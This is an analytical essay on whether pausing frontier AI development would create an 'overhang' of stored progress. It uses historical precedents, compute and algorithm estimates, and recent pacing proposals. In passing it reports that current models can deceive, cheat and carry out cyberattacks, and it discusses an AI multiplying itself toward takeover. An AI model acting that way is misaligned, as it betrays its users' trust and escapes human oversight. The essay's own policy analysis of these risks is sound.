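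History might show how often a forced pause leads to a burst of growth. Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in other technologies and concluded that there were none (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, 2023).

Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The graphs came from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced, and from the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuities. When a graph showed this pattern, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs, such as engines or steel, had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again without restriction.

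His closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Meanwhile engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They had not quite reached the pre-war trend when progress stalled again.

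This does resemble a hardware overhang, since the engines kept improving while the cars did not. But the recovery did not start until about five years after jet engines came on the market, when a jet car took the record. Heninger points out that even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and that people might have adopted jet engines sooner for a more important technology. AI laboratories have far more money than the builders of racing cars and would presumably use a surplus much faster.

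Optical cables look even more like the predicted pattern. Their capacity followed a trend, paused, and then grew rapidly until it had caught up with the trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Engineers improved the cables in generations, each of which brought rapid gains that then tailed off. Most new generations needed one significant advance, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought faster growth. Particle accelerators also improved slowly as existing designs approached their limits, then faster when physicists found new designs.

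Neither case is a precedent for a ban. The cables are more relevant to the discovery overhang, because they show that a step requiring several simultaneous advances can arrive late and be large.

Prohibition, which outlawed alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest example of a government imposing a ban and then completely reversing it. Industry became much more productive in those years, and alcohol producers in other countries presumably kept improving their methods, so one might expect alcohol to have become suddenly cheaper after the ban ended. Heninger could not find data on production costs before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a big fall in cost. This is weak evidence, because drinking habits, taxes and the Depression also affected consumption.

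#### Why pauses rarely lead to catch-up

Heninger offers three explanations, which he describes as speculative. One is that regulation seldom returns to its earlier level when a temporary ban is due to expire. The coalition that won the ban still exists, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Where a ban does end, rules stricter than the original ones often replace it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year prohibited some of these experiments and drew up strict guidelines for the rest. Regulators have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

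A ban also drives away people and money. New technologies depend on investors who expect large profits, and a ban makes those profits look doubtful. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but students would have chosen other careers and researchers would have moved to other fields.

Finally, the inputs may stop improving during a pause. Record-breaking cars accounted for practically none of the demand for jet engines, so a pause in car racing had no effect on engine research. AI companies, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and if they bought fewer, chipmakers would have less reason to improve their products or build factories. This seems the strongest of Heninger's explanations, and it has become stronger since he wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion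 on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Heninger cites nuclear power as evidence that nobody believes in overhang outside AI. American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation reversed the trend. Advocates say looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, which would return costs to their 1960s level, but none of them extends the old trend to the present and predicts reactors a million times cheaper. Heninger's trend line uses construction costs from only four years, 1963 to 1966. And because nobody has lifted the regulations, the example is evidence only of what people expect, not of what would happen to costs.

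The search as a whole has a similar weakness. Governments have rarely stopped an important technology and then lifted all restrictions on it, so a database of costs and output will contain few such cases, if any. Many of Heninger's graphs also had no clear trend to return to. His negative result is good evidence that technologies do not commonly catch up after a pause, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a complete ban and a complete repeal, the case Belrose fears.

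#### Warships after the naval treaties

A reader of Heninger's post proposed a better precedent. After the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the great powers almost stopped building battleships. The treaty limits lapsed in 1936. By the reader's count, the United States had seven large aircraft carriers and one small one when it entered World War II, and 34 large carriers and many more small ones in 1945. If a small carrier counts as 30% of a large one, that is an eightfold increase. Aircraft had also improved throughout the treaty years, which made each carrier far more useful.

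Heninger found that figures for total naval tonnage seemed to show an overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with supply ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The historian also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that it would not have had thirty by 1945 without the treaties or the war.

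The historian's explanation is more convincing, since the expansion followed the wartime budget. But the example is still relevant to AI. If fear of a rival ended an AI pause, it would probably also bring in a lot of money, which developers would spend on chips and ideas that had improved during the pause.

### A three-year pause in numbers

The size of a pause overhang depends mostly on what continues while AI development is on hold. Suppose a worldwide ban stops all large training runs and all research on algorithms for three years, and then ends in a day.

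The narrowest estimate counts only better chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a figure from Epoch AI that the training compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, almost the same rate as Belrose's. After three years, a laboratory with its old budget could afford 1.3³, or about 2.2 times as much compute. At the sixfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, that is worth

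ln(2.2) / ln(6) ≈ 0.44 years

or about five months. With the faster 1.5-fold hardware trend that Genewein and colleagues use, it would be eight months.

Spending makes a much bigger difference. If investment in AI hardware also keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, laboratories will have (1.3 × 2.5)³, or about 34, times as much compute after three years, which is worth two years. Compute has recently grown slightly more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, counting both better chips and more of them. Three years at that rate would increase compute 18-fold, which is worth about 19 months.

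Companies would probably not keep spending like this on chips for training runs that the law forbids. Each tenfold increase in the scale of compute also adds about a year to the time it takes to build a cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A 34-fold increase would therefore add about a year and a half, and companies would have to start building well before they knew when the ban would end. They might do it if they could use the new chips to serve customers in the meantime.

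If spending stayed flat, the gain would fall back to 2.2-fold. If weaker demand also halved the rate at which chips improve, the gain would be only 1.5-fold, equivalent to less than three months of algorithmic progress. If nobody bought any chips, developers would resume with less compute than they had when they stopped. Epoch AI estimates that 30% of hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, which would leave about a third of the stock after three years.

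These conversions depend on how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues compared models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 2.2-fold gain equals seven and a half months of progress, and the 34-fold gain equals 2.8 years.

#### If research on algorithms continues

A cap on the largest training runs is much easier to enforce than a ban on research, so laboratories might keep improving their methods in small experiments. Those improvements could then build up on top of improvements in chips.

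Barnett's 2025 study estimates how much algorithmic progress would continue under limits on computing. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how many operations the original experiments for each took and how powerful the machines were. Then he counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half could have gone ahead under either a cap equal to the total operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or a cap of eight H100 chips.

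The Transformer, the biggest design change of the past decade, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across a large cluster, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s, so a limit on hardware would have blocked it even though a limit on total operations would not.

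As a rough estimate, if doing half of the innovations preserves half of the growth in algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would improve 2.4-fold a year during the pause instead of sixfold. The table compares this with other assumptions. Its last column gives the stored gain as a share, on a logarithmic scale, of the 7,400-fold growth in effective compute that three ordinary years would have brought.

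| What continues during the pause | Gain in compute | Gain in algorithms | Total gain | Lost progress recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 2.2-fold | none | 2.2-fold | 9% |
| Better chips and growing spending | 34-fold | none | 34-fold | 40% |
| The same, with research at half pace | 34-fold | 15-fold | about 500-fold | 70% |
| The same, with research at full pace | 34-fold | 216-fold | about 7,400-fold | 100% |

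So a pause that applied only to the largest training runs could store up nearly all the progress it was meant to delay. A commenter in one online debate reached an even larger figure, about 32,000-fold for a three-year pause, by assuming that chips and algorithms would each improve fourfold and spending would double every year. The assumed rate for chips is three times the measured rate, which is hard to justify, but the commenter was right that algorithms would supply a large part of the total.

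The half-pace estimate could be too high or too low. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and most of the later work to check that a method works in large models. He also notes that the compute behind each new innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would block more innovations over time. A ban on large runs would keep researchers from finding methods whose advantage appears only at large scale, such as the corrected training recipe that DeepMind found with Chinchilla. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would learn to waste less of it, and might look for methods that suit small machines.

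#### What a sudden release would cost

Even complete catch-up would only bring AI back to the level it would have reached without the pause. In every row of the table, the world reaches each level of capability no sooner than it would without a pause. A pause adds years before the dangerous systems arrive but may remove months of experience with the systems just below them, so the case against pausing depends on whether those months matter more than the added years.

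Like McAleese, Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable near the end of AI development. But a pause shortens that final period only if laboratories use up the surplus faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. A 2023 essay on overhangs makes this point against people who already expect the last stages to take only a year or two. If catching up takes about as long, they lose no time. By that reasoning, a 34-fold surplus is a problem if laboratories can use it in one six-month training run. On the trend of sixfold growth a year, the same increase would have taken two years, and laboratories would have built and tested perhaps four generations of models along the way.

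Releasing the surplus gradually would help. But if a government wanted to return training compute to its old trend over the five years after a pause, while available compute kept growing 3.25-fold a year, it would have to let the cap rise about 6.6-fold a year to release a 34-fold surplus. That is twice the usual rate. Belrose anticipated this, saying that a phase-out could not fully solve the problem because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve unusually fast. Her objection assumes that the government wants to return to the old trend. If it let the cap rise only 3.25-fold a year, the surplus would never be released for training, although it could be used to run many copies of any dangerous model that somebody built.

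### Racing ahead to use up the surplus

Some people have concluded from hardware overhang that developers should advance as fast as possible. They argue that if the smartest AI always needed most of the world's compute to run, no single discovery could suddenly produce thousands of fast copies of it, and society would have time to adapt.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument for racing ahead. The supplement argues that an AI using a large fraction of the world's compute might be able to invent algorithms and chips that would soon allow a thousand smarter AIs. It sees plenty of room for improvement, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. And if the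 compute is needed mainly for training, the same machines can run copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

The point about training is sound, and it means that using every available chip for training may enlarge a run-time overhang. The comparison with a light bulb is less persuasive. The brain shows that a physical system can think on very little power, but nobody knows how much of that efficiency a better program could achieve on ordinary processors.

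Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that hardware overhang was a reason to move quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. They take this as evidence that the argument was an excuse. They may be right, but the argument could still be sound. The expansion does weaken it, however, because racing can use up a surplus of chips only if the stock does not grow in response. In practice, better models attracted more customers and investors, who paid for more chips.

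In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht makes a milder case for continuing AI development. He argues that researchers have found each important method about as early as the hardware allowed, so there is now little or no compute overhang, and that infrastructure shortages keep slowing progress. That is broadly right for the largest design changes, but some gains, including those from better training text and reasoning models, could have come earlier on existing hardware if researchers had had the ideas.

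### Pacing instead of pausing

By 2026 the debate had moved from pausing to "pacing". In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above some level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, regards a pause as a blunder because it halts progress and resumes it later from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as circumstances require. He also warns that nobody has settled how pacing would work in practice.

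In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down AI development. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This answers one of Belrose's main objections, because better models have made it much less true that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing better to study than GPT-4.

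#### Moving chips to other work

Dean and Larsen make the most concrete proposal. They want companies to limit the share of their compute that goes to capabilities research and shift the rest to customers and safety, with independent auditors checking the figures. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

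This plan would create a pause overhang in the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative company, research on capabilities takes 64% of compute. If that share fell to 15% and the cap later collapsed, the company could more than quadruple its research compute almost immediately by reassigning those chips, which would already be in its own data centres. By the same conversion as before, a 4.3-fold increase equals about ten months of algorithmic progress. Customers would keep paying, so the company could keep buying chips, and its stock of them might grow faster than under a complete halt. The advantage over a halt is that researchers would still be building and studying better models in the meantime, though more slowly.

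Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, sees the reserve of chips as a strength. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads in research by only a few months. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its chips and speed up again if it had to. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might cause little delay overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

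The reserve reassures strategists because it lets a country speed up at will. That ability is also a safety concern, because the country could speed up in a panic, and would probably make the decision when relations with its rival were at their worst.

#### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.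 Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Such short waits would store up little progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, it grows by about 7% in 14 days and by a factor of about 1.6 in 90 days. Any jump at the end of the wait could be no larger than that, because researchers would keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

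Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled how long the proposals would delay automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in the models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

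The model estimated that a six-week delay to pretraining would cause a net delay of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If the model is roughly right, a company that stops one kind of training but continues its other research makes up more than nine tenths of the lost time. This is close to the full catch-up in the table and happens for the same reason, because almost everything else continues.

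Critics who want much more delay therefore have to restrict research as well as training. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.
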